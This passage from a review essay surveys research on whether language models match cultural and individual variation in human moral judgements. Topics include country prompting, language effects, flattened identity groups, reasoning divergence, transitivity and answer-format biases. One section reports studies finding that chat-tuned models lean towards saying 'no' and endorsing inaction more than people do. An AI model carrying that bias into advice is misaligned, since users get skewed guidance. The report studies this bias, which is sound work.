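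A rough calculation from the table shows that the models gained little from knowing a society's name. The baseline for comparison gives every society the same rating for a scenario, set at the true worldwide average. With their errors in level removed, GPT-5's estimates would have a squared error about 2% lower than the baseline's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's would be about 9% lower, and Claude Opus 4.6's would be no better. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

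The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking. In general, they were better at telling societies apart when respondents objected to a behaviour mainly because they found it vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about these cultural differences. If so, a model's training text could include evidence that a public kiss causes more offence in one country than another, but nothing about where people object to reading a newspaper at the table.

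Errors were also smaller for more developed societies, which tended to have more typical norms and ratings that varied more from one scenario to another. When the researchers adjusted for these two features, most of the apparent bias towards rich countries disappeared, and in some cases all of it. A model whose estimates stay near the worldwide average will do worst on unusual societies, rich or poor.

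Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without naming any society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to its estimates for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. But for every model, several other societies' actual ratings were closer than Americans' were, so the default ratings resemble the models' estimates for Americans more than Americans' actual ratings.

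Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) report a more favourable result in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) ten World Values Survey questions about 40 countries. They used the answers to place each country on a well-known map with two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The models generally put countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, though they tended to lag several years behind. The models were worse at tracking change over time. When the prompt named earlier survey years, they captured only part of the real movement, showed movement in countries that had barely changed, and rarely reproduced a reversal of direction.

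These four models are newer than those in the norms study, so some of the difference may come from improvements in the models. The tasks also differ, since researchers have written about the World Values Survey and its map for decades, and the map combines ten questions into two scores, so errors on individual questions can cancel out. The models may reproduce a country's general outlook without being able to work out how its people judge a particular act, which they would need to do to predict answers to moral dilemmas.

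### The language of the question

People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom say where they live, so their language may be the only clue. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether that clue is enough. They had GPT-4o mini answer the 13 questions about which acts can be justified that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model answered each question ten times in every language the surveys had used. They then calculated a score for each country from the answers in its languages, weighting each language by the number of people there who had taken the survey in it.

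The language did change the answers, but not in a way that preserved the differences between countries. The match with survey answers was best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries came out closer together than they really are, while distances within each of these two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. The effect depended on the topic:

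- **Cheating and bribery.** The model condemned these acts almost without exception, in every language, and more strictly than people did.
- **Sex, abortion, divorce and euthanasia.** The answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries. This topic accounts for most of the compression between Western and other countries.
- **Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty.** The model was more accepting than people outside the West. For Western countries, its errors went in both directions.
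- **Political violence.** People nearly everywhere rejected it, but the model often gave middling answers and made countries look more different than they are.

On the second topic, Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the model's error outside the West. They describe the model as more restrictive than local people, but they attribute the error to a shift towards the more accepting Western range, which would make the model more permissive.

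Some of the lost differences also result from the study's design. Everyone surveyed in Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Uruguay answered in Spanish, so the model gives these countries identical scores. The same is true of Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Morocco, where everyone answered in Arabic. This is a fair test of what users get when they write in Spanish and reveal nothing else about themselves, but not of whether the model can represent how Mexicans differ from Argentinians.

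*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, summarises earlier work in which naming the country in the prompt brought later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71–81% of countries but did not remove their Western default. Eriksson and colleagues named the society and also wrote the prompt in the local language, covering 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Compared with English prompts that named the society, these prompts raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. They also increased the differences between societies in the models' answers, though these differences were still too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real difference between them in either English or Arabic.

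In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate Moral Machine dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. For each of six features, such as age, they calculated how often a model spared one side, for instance the young. They measured how far these six shares were from those of people in the countries where each language is spoken. This distance can range from 0 to 2.45, and only three models, all versions of Llama, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people because it made nearly all-or-nothing choices, such as sparing humans over animals every time.

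Judging by the website's overall results, a model that chose at random would score roughly 0.5, so even the best models were little closer to people than random choice, if at all. This weakens the study's most encouraging finding, that most models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers, because similar performance across languages means little if it is close to chance in most of them. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

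A model's answer can also change between languages for reasons unrelated to culture. When Jin and colleagues reworded dilemmas five ways within the same language, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 75.9% of cases. Translation changes the wording too, so some of the apparent cultural differences may be sensitivity to phrasing. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar criticism of survey-based tests in general. Their experiments cast doubt on these tests' assumptions that a model's match with a culture doesn't depend on the test's design, that it carries over from one set of issues to another, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture.

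### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

So far the survey answers have served as the truth that models should match. That is reasonable only if each question measures the same thing in every country, a condition that survey researchers call measurement invariance. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a continuing debate about which survey instruments meet this condition.

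Answers to the revised Moral Foundations questionnaire are difficult to compare across countries and social groups because they may reflect people's circumstances as well as their moral views. One of its purity statements is that people should prefer natural medicines to chemically identical artificial ones, and answers may depend on which medicines people can get. One of its loyalty statements is that everyone should defend their country if called upon, and answers may depend on whether their country is at war.

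Populations may also use the scale differently. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a person's score, so a population that readily agrees with statements, or favours high numbers, will score higher on all six values. This habit could explain some of the "moral concern" that models failed to predict in Nigeria or Morocco. It can't explain all of it, because the size and direction of the errors varied between values. Eriksson and colleagues dealt with the problem by subtracting each society's average error before comparing accuracy between societies.

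How researchers process survey answers can also create differences. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, replaced "don't know" and missing answers with 0 before averaging ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. If those zeros entered the averages, a country would look stricter the more its people declined to answer.

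Two surveys can disagree about which countries care most about a value. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) converted World Values Survey answers into moral foundation scores and compared them with averages from the moral foundations questionnaire for 15 countries. The two country rankings had correlations of at least 0.84 on purity, loyalty and authority, but weak or negative correlations on the other foundations. The conversion may be partly to blame, since the World Values Survey was not designed to measure these foundations. Still, a model could rank countries correctly on care by one survey and wrongly by the other. The finding that models underestimate purity therefore seems more reliable than the findings about care and equality.

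### What people in different countries share

Tests that focus on differences can make cultures look further apart than they are. In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) developed a mathematical theory of how people decide in moral dilemmas. They used values collected from people in the United States to accurately predict which options British and Chinese respondents would choose and how long they would take. They argue that people in different cultures put similar values on what is at stake, but differ in their bias towards one decision or the other, which reflects how bad they think each kind of mistake would be.

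The trolley results from 42 countries fit this picture, since the switch got more support than the push in all of them. In a simplified version of the theory, the log odds of accepting a sacrifice are a shared value $v$ for the dilemma plus a bias $b$ for the country:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v + b$$

A bias that lowers support for the push from 51% to 32% also lowers support for the switch from 81% to about 66%. The switch still has more support than the push in every country, but the majority answer to the push changes.

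If this is right, a language model trained mostly on American text could still learn much that holds in other countries. It would need separate information about each country's bias to get the proportions right, and sometimes even the majority. But the evidence covers only three countries. Cohen and colleagues explain the shared values by their role in choices that aid survival, so the theory may apply less well to questions about chastity or divorce.

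Shared judgements can also make a model look better at representing countries than it is. Mohammadi and colleagues compared about 20 models with two surveys of moral attitudes. Many older or smaller models had correlations near or below zero, while GPT-4o reached 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on a Pew Research Center survey. These correlations were calculated over every combination of country and topic, so a model can get a positive one just by rating theft as worse than divorce everywhere, as people in most countries do. Eriksson and colleagues analysed each scenario separately, which removes this advantage, and found correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The models captured differences between acts within a society much better than differences between societies.

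### Identity groups within a country

Country averages can't show whether a model has lost the variation within a country, and that variation can be large. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese participants' answers to the revised Moral Foundations questionnaire were, on average, slightly more similar to Americans' answers than to other Chinese participants' answers. Language models, including those made in China, showed a much stronger similarity to Americans.

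*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early data set for studying groups within a country. It uses 15 Pew polls on subjects such as privacy, politics and health, and records how often each of 60 American demographic groups gave each answer. Comparing a model's answers with these full distributions can show when the model matches a group's average but not the disagreement within the group. The models of that time are now obsolete, but this method remains useful.

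Multiple-choice answers don't show how a model speaks for a group, so Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, including combinations such as Black women. Some participants wrote about what life is like for someone with their identity, about political issues such as immigration, and about whether certain messages were toxic. Others answered as they imagined a member of the group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were instructed to speak from the same perspectives and gave 100 answers for each.

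Wang and colleagues first tested whether a model's answers were closer to what members of a group say about themselves or to what outsiders imagine they would say. They used six measures, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and position on a five-point scale, which gave 24 comparisons across four models for each identity on the question about daily life. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the results were similar for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, but not for White people. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for instance, it focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

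Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because online text seldom states who wrote it, and when a text mentions an identity, the author is often someone outside the group. Part of the result could also come from the study's design, because the models and the outsiders were both asked to play someone else, and anyone given that task may exaggerate the identity. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents give them the same instruction, so the misportrayal matters for that use whatever its cause.

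Wang and colleagues then tested for flattening with four measures of how much the answers varied. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the scale's five points. Answers the models wrote as non-binary people often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if everyone in the group used "they", though one real participant used both "he" and "they". *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) found a similar narrowing when GPT-4o, Gemini and other models wrote morals for stories in 14 pairings of language and culture. The models overused common values and underused rarer ones.

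Wang and colleagues' evidence for flattening is more convincing than their explanation of it. They blame training with cross-entropy, which they say rewards a model for producing the more likely output. But cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't favour the majority answer. Fine-tuning is a more plausible cause. All four models had gone through it, and Sorensen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave a narrower range of survey answers than their base versions. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that alignment training made the two GPT models especially flat.

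Their prediction that newer models will keep the same limitations depends partly on what causes flattening. If fine-tuning is responsible, developers could reduce flattening without changing how models first learn from text. The study also contains few moral judgements. The closest are the ratings of toxic messages, where the models' answers were no closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members, but varied less than people's answers did. For moral verdicts, flattening may therefore be a more serious problem than resembling outsiders.

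## Experiments on what lies behind matching verdicts

A driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says there is no need because the car is stolen. Three people and several language models all rejected this excuse. Two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Binary-choice accuracy counts these answers as full agreement.

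Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared verdicts and reasons on 500 items, 100 from each of the five parts of ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 had majority accuracies between 88.3% and 88.9%, and four smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 78.5% and 85.9%.

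In three of the five parts, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. For an act they judged wrong, they marked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. The overlap between two raters is the number of principles that both marked, divided by the number that either marked:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

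The first two rows of the table give the overlap between raters' reasons. If one rater marks harm and respect and another marks only harm, the overlap is 0.5. The other two rows give the share of rater pairs who picked the same reason from a list when each rater could pick only one.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
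| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why a claim about justice is reasonable or not | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Two people overlapped by only 0.420, so most of the gap between 0.350 and perfect overlap also exists between people. This makes 0.350 less surprising than it looks beside an accuracy of almost 89%. Two people who condemn a cruel lie may mark different principles without disagreeing, because the lie is both harmful and dishonest.

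The gap between the models' 0.350 and the 0.420 still suggests that their reasons differ from people's in a consistent direction. A model that marked the most popular reasons could have scored above 0.420, just as a majority picker can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. However, the last column pools the frontier models with the four smaller ones, so it may understate how well the best models do. All five annotators also had a broadly Central European background, and people from elsewhere might overlap with them no more than the models did.

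Better evidence comes from the reasons people and models chose. When judging excuses, people most often marked "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier models marked "morally wrong" in 57.0% of cases. The principle people chose most often for excuses was keeping promises, which the models chose much less often. On everyday acts, both chose harm most often, but the frontier models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%).

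Such differences can lead to different verdicts in other cases. Suppose the car thief had already paid the toll online. Someone who cares only whether the excuse is relevant to the toll would now accept it, while someone reacting to the theft might not. Part of the difference may come from the answer list, though, because raters could pick only one answer and the original excuse is both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing.

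Models with similar accuracy also differed in their reasons. Claude matched the majority label 88.9% of the time and Gemini 88.7%, but Claude's mix of reasons was much closer to people's.

### Why the whistleblower did it

People who agree that someone acted well may still disagree about that person's motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

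The table shows how average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

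People and models agreed that reporting showed better character and a stronger sense of duty. Every model also saw a stronger wish to help, but people on average did not, and people saw more hostility than any model did. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove these differences. If people's average for the wish to help was about zero because they were divided, the models reproduced one side of that disagreement.

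The motives probably wouldn't change many verdicts. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating only 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. The link was even weaker in four of the five models, but the drop was small because the link was already weak in people. Both people and models rated motives and character together, so the data can't show that they used one to decide the other. All the results also come from a single story.

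The study is stronger evidence against validating models by correlation. In the version of the story that the smaller sample read, the models' character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, but each correlation was calculated from only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated keeping quiet and going to the newspaper almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.08.

### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

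A model could match people on many single questions and still give answers that are inconsistent with each other. If it judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than cruelty, but cruelty worse than disloyalty, its choices are not transitive, and no ranking could produce them. Disagreement between people can produce such a cycle in majority votes, but it can't explain one in a single model's choices.

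In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity. They used one-sentence scenarios that each violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For example, a boy throwing rocks at cows violates physical care, and a mayor who calls the neighbouring town much better violates loyalty. The scenarios came in six groups of seven, from severe to mild. Each group made 21 pairs, and the model had to say which act in each pair was worse. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets for each model and 60 in all.

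Wasson and colleagues read each model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers. This method ruled out Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities, and required switching off reasoning in every model. The results therefore describe how GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick answered without reasoning first, between January and April 2026.

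Because the answers are probabilities, transitivity needs a statistical definition. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that a model judges $x$ worse than $y$. The study used three versions:

- The **weak utility model** requires a single ranking such that $P_{xy} \geq 0.5$ whenever $x$ ranks above $y$.
- The **high certainty model** requires the same with $P_{xy} \geq 0.9$.
- The **general random utility model** allows many rankings. The probabilities must be ones that could arise from drawing a ranking at random from a fixed mix and answering according to it.

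In symbols, the third version requires weights $w_R$ on the possible rankings $R$, adding up to 1, such that

$$P_{xy} = \sum_{R:\ x \text{ above } y} w_R$$

One consequence is that $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz}$ can never exceed 1.

The third version bears most directly on whether a model can represent a divided population. If everyone in a population has a consistent ranking, the population's proportions always pass, even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example of three equal groups, two-thirds put care above fairness, two-thirds put fairness above loyalty and one-third put care above loyalty. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. A model that matched the proportions of such a population would also pass.

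| Version | Separate choice sets that passed | Models that passed after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, at least 50% | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
| One ranking, at least 90% | 8 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
| A mix of rankings | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first version on 10 of its 12 sets, the second on 6 and the third on 5. Llama 4 passed them on 4, 1 and 0 sets, respectively.

These results show more order than the study's emphasis on instability suggests. Only 0.24% of the possible ways to choose between seven things in pairs are transitive, so a model choosing at random would almost never pass the weakest version. The third version is very strict for a decisive model. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 break its limit of 1, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 both had sets that passed the 90% version but failed this one. Some of the 47 failures may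 be tiny, so measuring how far each set missed would be more informative than counting failures.

The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two situations in every pair changed the ranking or how the choices broke transitivity. On the most severe scenarios, Grok ranked violations of liberty worst and violations of loyalty least bad in one order, and the two traded places in the other. The two full rankings show that Grok changed its answer on 20 of the 21 pairs, yet both passed the weakest test.

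Transitive choices don't prove that a model weighs moral values. If the situations in each pair appear in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first one will produce a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the list.

### What averaging adds and removes

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 choice sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. A mix of rankings could produce Gemini's averaged probabilities, but not the probabilities from any of its separate sets. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matched for only one of the six groups of scenarios.

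The averages pool one model's answers to different questions rather than the views of different people. Still, they show another way an aggregate profile can describe choices that nobody, or in this case no model, made.

Averaging over both orders is the standard way to cancel a preference for one position, so Wasson and colleagues are too harsh on that part of the procedure when they call the tidy ranking an artefact of averaging. Suppose a model would call cruelty worse than disloyalty with probability 0.6 if order had no effect, and the order of the options adds or subtracts 0.3. The probability will be 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and averaging the two recovers the 0.6.

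Averaging over different scenarios is harder to defend, because the resulting ranking may reflect how bad the particular acts were. A model may simply have recognised that throwing a cat across a room is worse than joking about one's employer. People had earlier rated every scenario for wrongness on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were highest for physical care (3.15) and sanctity (3.13) and lowest for authority (2.5) and loyalty (2.1). GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averaged rankings have the same top two and bottom two principles.

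The test follows an earlier one with human participants by Regenwetter and colleagues. According to Wasson and colleagues, people's moral choices were transitive under suitable statistical models, and most people also ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. But researchers can estimate a person's probabilities only by pooling repeated answers, so the fairest comparison is with the language models' averages, most of which also passed the test. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that people's moral choices are more orderly than language models' choices.

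### Saying no and doing nothing

Rewording a question can change a model's answer as easily as reordering the options can. For example, your roommate might have a serious problem while you are on an important call. Someone who answers "no" to both "Should I leave the call to help?" and "Should I stay on the call instead of helping?" has given you contradictory advice.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with three samples of 285 to 491 people. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", while people didn't. The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often endorsed doing nothing.

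Omission bias, a preference for inaction, can make language models look more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in an unpleasant job that helps many people. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and the difference would come entirely from the models' omission bias.

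On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

A benchmark can reward this bias by accident. A model that always answers "no" scores 100% if every question asks whether some bad act is acceptable, but 50% if half the questions ask whether the act is unacceptable.

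Fine-tuning for chat probably caused both biases. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) explains that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the base version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did not. The comparison is good because all three systems share the same starting point, though it covers only one family of models.

### Word, position and verdict

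A model may answer "no" because of a moral view, a bias towards the word itself or a bias towards its position on the page. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He asked about 20 dilemmas in many versions. Some versions asked whether the model approved of a course of action and others whether it opposed it, with either "yes" or "no" printed first.

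Let $d$ be the share of answers that favour a course of action when "yes" is the way to favour it, minus the share when "no" is. A model that responds only to the content has $d = 0$. If $d_1$ is the result with "yes" printed first and $d_2$ the result with "no" printed first, then

$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2} \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $d_1$ of −0.91, meaning that it favoured a course of action 91 percentage points less often when doing so required a "yes". The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so most of the bias was towards the word "no". Some of this model's answers were unusable, which makes the exact figures less certain.

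OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had a $d_1$ of only −0.08, so an ordinary check would have found almost no bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with an effect of 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. On yes-or-no questions, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled out this tendency.

Reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero and, at the highest setting, reduced Luna's tendency to affirm from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the position effect but not the word effect. Reasoning might therefore improve Wasson and colleagues' transitivity results, but this is not certain.

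Huang's most encouraging result came when models wrote their decisions in their own words and other models classified each text by the option chosen. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the texts. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with numerical ratings that the deciding models gave separately. The models therefore had fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, and the yes-or-no format distorted those leanings, but these results don't show whether they resemble people's.

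Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and argued that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements cannot stand. This criticism is fair for studies that present the options in a fixed order, but it goes too far for studies that randomise the order. With randomisation, a tendency to choose the option in one position makes a model's preferences look weaker than they are, but it doesn't create a preference for the young or for pedestrians.

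### Changing the facts that matter

A good judge should change a verdict when the morally relevant facts change. Models often failed to do so when Schröder and colleagues reworded familiar scenarios. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made gentler changes to 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas by Scherrer and colleagues. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader. The new versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or turned the strangers in danger into the reader's family.

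Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also shifted, most in response to family ties (12.2 points), then suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). Consequences had the largest effect on most models.

Sauter and Schirmer also compared the models' shifts with people's, dilemma by dilemma. OpenHermes 2.5, a small older model, agreed with people on 35% of the original dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on more of the originals, 50%, but its correlations were lower, at 0.40 and 0.20. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that matching people's verdicts does not imply matching their sensitivity to context.

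The survey is too small to establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. If the 132 participants were spread evenly over four versions of each dilemma, about 33 people judged each version. Chance error in a single dilemma's shift would then be around 12 percentage points, as large as the average shift. Correlations over 20 figures this noisy can easily be off by 0.2 or more. A larger survey with the same design would be among the best tests of whether models respond to the same considerations as people.

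### Adding a compromise

A two-option test also doesn't show how people and models respond when they can reject both options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two choices to 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original options left out. Five people and 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged each dilemma.

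Among people, one of the new options won in about 61% of the dilemmas, and compromises were the most popular choice overall. In an earlier experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, 71% of 1,745 people likewise chose a middle course at least once when judging dilemmas about war. A majority for one of two options may exist only because people had no better option to choose, as with the Moral Machine's forced choices between men and women.

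The models' average looks much the same, at about 60%, but it combines results that differ greatly. People wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Who judged | New options chosen, when people wrote them | New options chosen, when GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models may prefer the way a language model writes. They may also be responding to quality, since expert evaluators rated GPT-5's compromises as better balanced than human ones. But people's choices didn't depend on who wrote the options, so models and people were at least reacting to different things. The two groups contained different dilemmas, which could also explain the result, but only if the dilemmas differed in a way that affected only models.

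Choi and colleagues stress that models agreed with people more often when people chose a new option. In those cases, the models also chose one of the new options 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% agreement when people kept to an original option. Much of this difference would appear even if the models chose at random, as long as they favored new options. A model that picked new options in a random 60% of dilemmas would agree with people 60% of the time when they chose a new option and 40% of the time when they kept to an original one. The models beat those rates by 5 to 10 points, so they were only slightly better than chance at predicting which dilemmas people would want to compromise on.

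### Performance and competence

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes two things a test might measure, moral performance and moral competence. Wasson and colleagues describe performance as giving appropriate answers, and competence as giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that says "no" to everything can perform well on a list of bad acts without any competence. Haas and colleagues also argue that a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments instead of just one.

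Snoswell and colleagues make the related argument that where reasonable people disagree about a hard moral question, there is no correct answer for a model to match. They would instead hold a model to the standards we apply to one another: its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They add that almost every test gives the model a short scenario in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, whereas an adviser in real life has to notice those facts first.

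As with Centaur, the reasons behind a model's correct answer matter less if the aim is only to forecast what people will choose. When a model gives advice, its reasons matter in every conversation, because a user who can't check the verdict can still judge the argument.

When a model is asked for its reasons, the ones it states may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Wu and Dreher cite this as a reason to compare patterns of ratings instead of explanations. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge the problem too, and say that their study measures only the reasons models express. A model might mark "respect" because the word often appears in moral explanations, even if it played no part in the verdict. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none checked whether the justifications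 were the real basis for the verdicts.

People's explanations can also mislead, so an imperfect match between their stated reasons and a model's is weak evidence against the model. Changing the facts is a better test than asking for an explanation. An evaluator could replace the stolen car at the toll booth with a borrowed one. If the model's stated reason for judging the first excuse morally wrong was the theft, but it rejected the second just as firmly, its verdict did not depend on the theft.

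## Methods for making models represent disagreement

Asking a model the same question 500 times is different from asking 500 people, who have different upbringings, religions and experiences. Every run uses the same model and prompt, and only the random choice of words changes. If the model gives one answer a probability of 97%, about 485 of the 500 runs will return it, however divided people are. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier findings that models' answer probabilities are usually much more concentrated than people's actual opinions.

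One obvious fix is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. If the model gives answer A a probability of $q$ on a two-option question, a temperature of $T$ changes it to $q_T$, where

$$\ln\frac{q_T}{1-q_T} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Raising the temperature to 4 lowers a model's probability for answer A from 97% to 70%. This matches the population if 70% of people choose A, but the same setting also produces 70% on questions where 97% of people agree. No temperature can bring A below 50%, so the model still assigns A the higher probability when most people choose B.

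Telling the model in each run to answer as a randomly chosen person doesn't help much. Each run has no record of the other answers, and the most common answer is always the safest guess about a stranger.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested models on flips of a biased coin. The models' next-word probabilities were badly calibrated, but their answers were much better calibrated when they stated the odds or wrote out 30 flips in a single reply. More generally, a model may describe a distribution well and still fail to sample from it, which the researchers call a "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

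### Asking for the proportions

If models describe distributions better than they sample from them, researchers can ask a model what share of people would give each answer. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested this on 144 short moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 to 4. In one condition, the model rated each scenario 500 times. In another, it estimated once what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings. In a third, it estimated only the average and standard deviation of people's ratings, and the researchers turned these into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

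They compared each result with people's answers using total variation distance:

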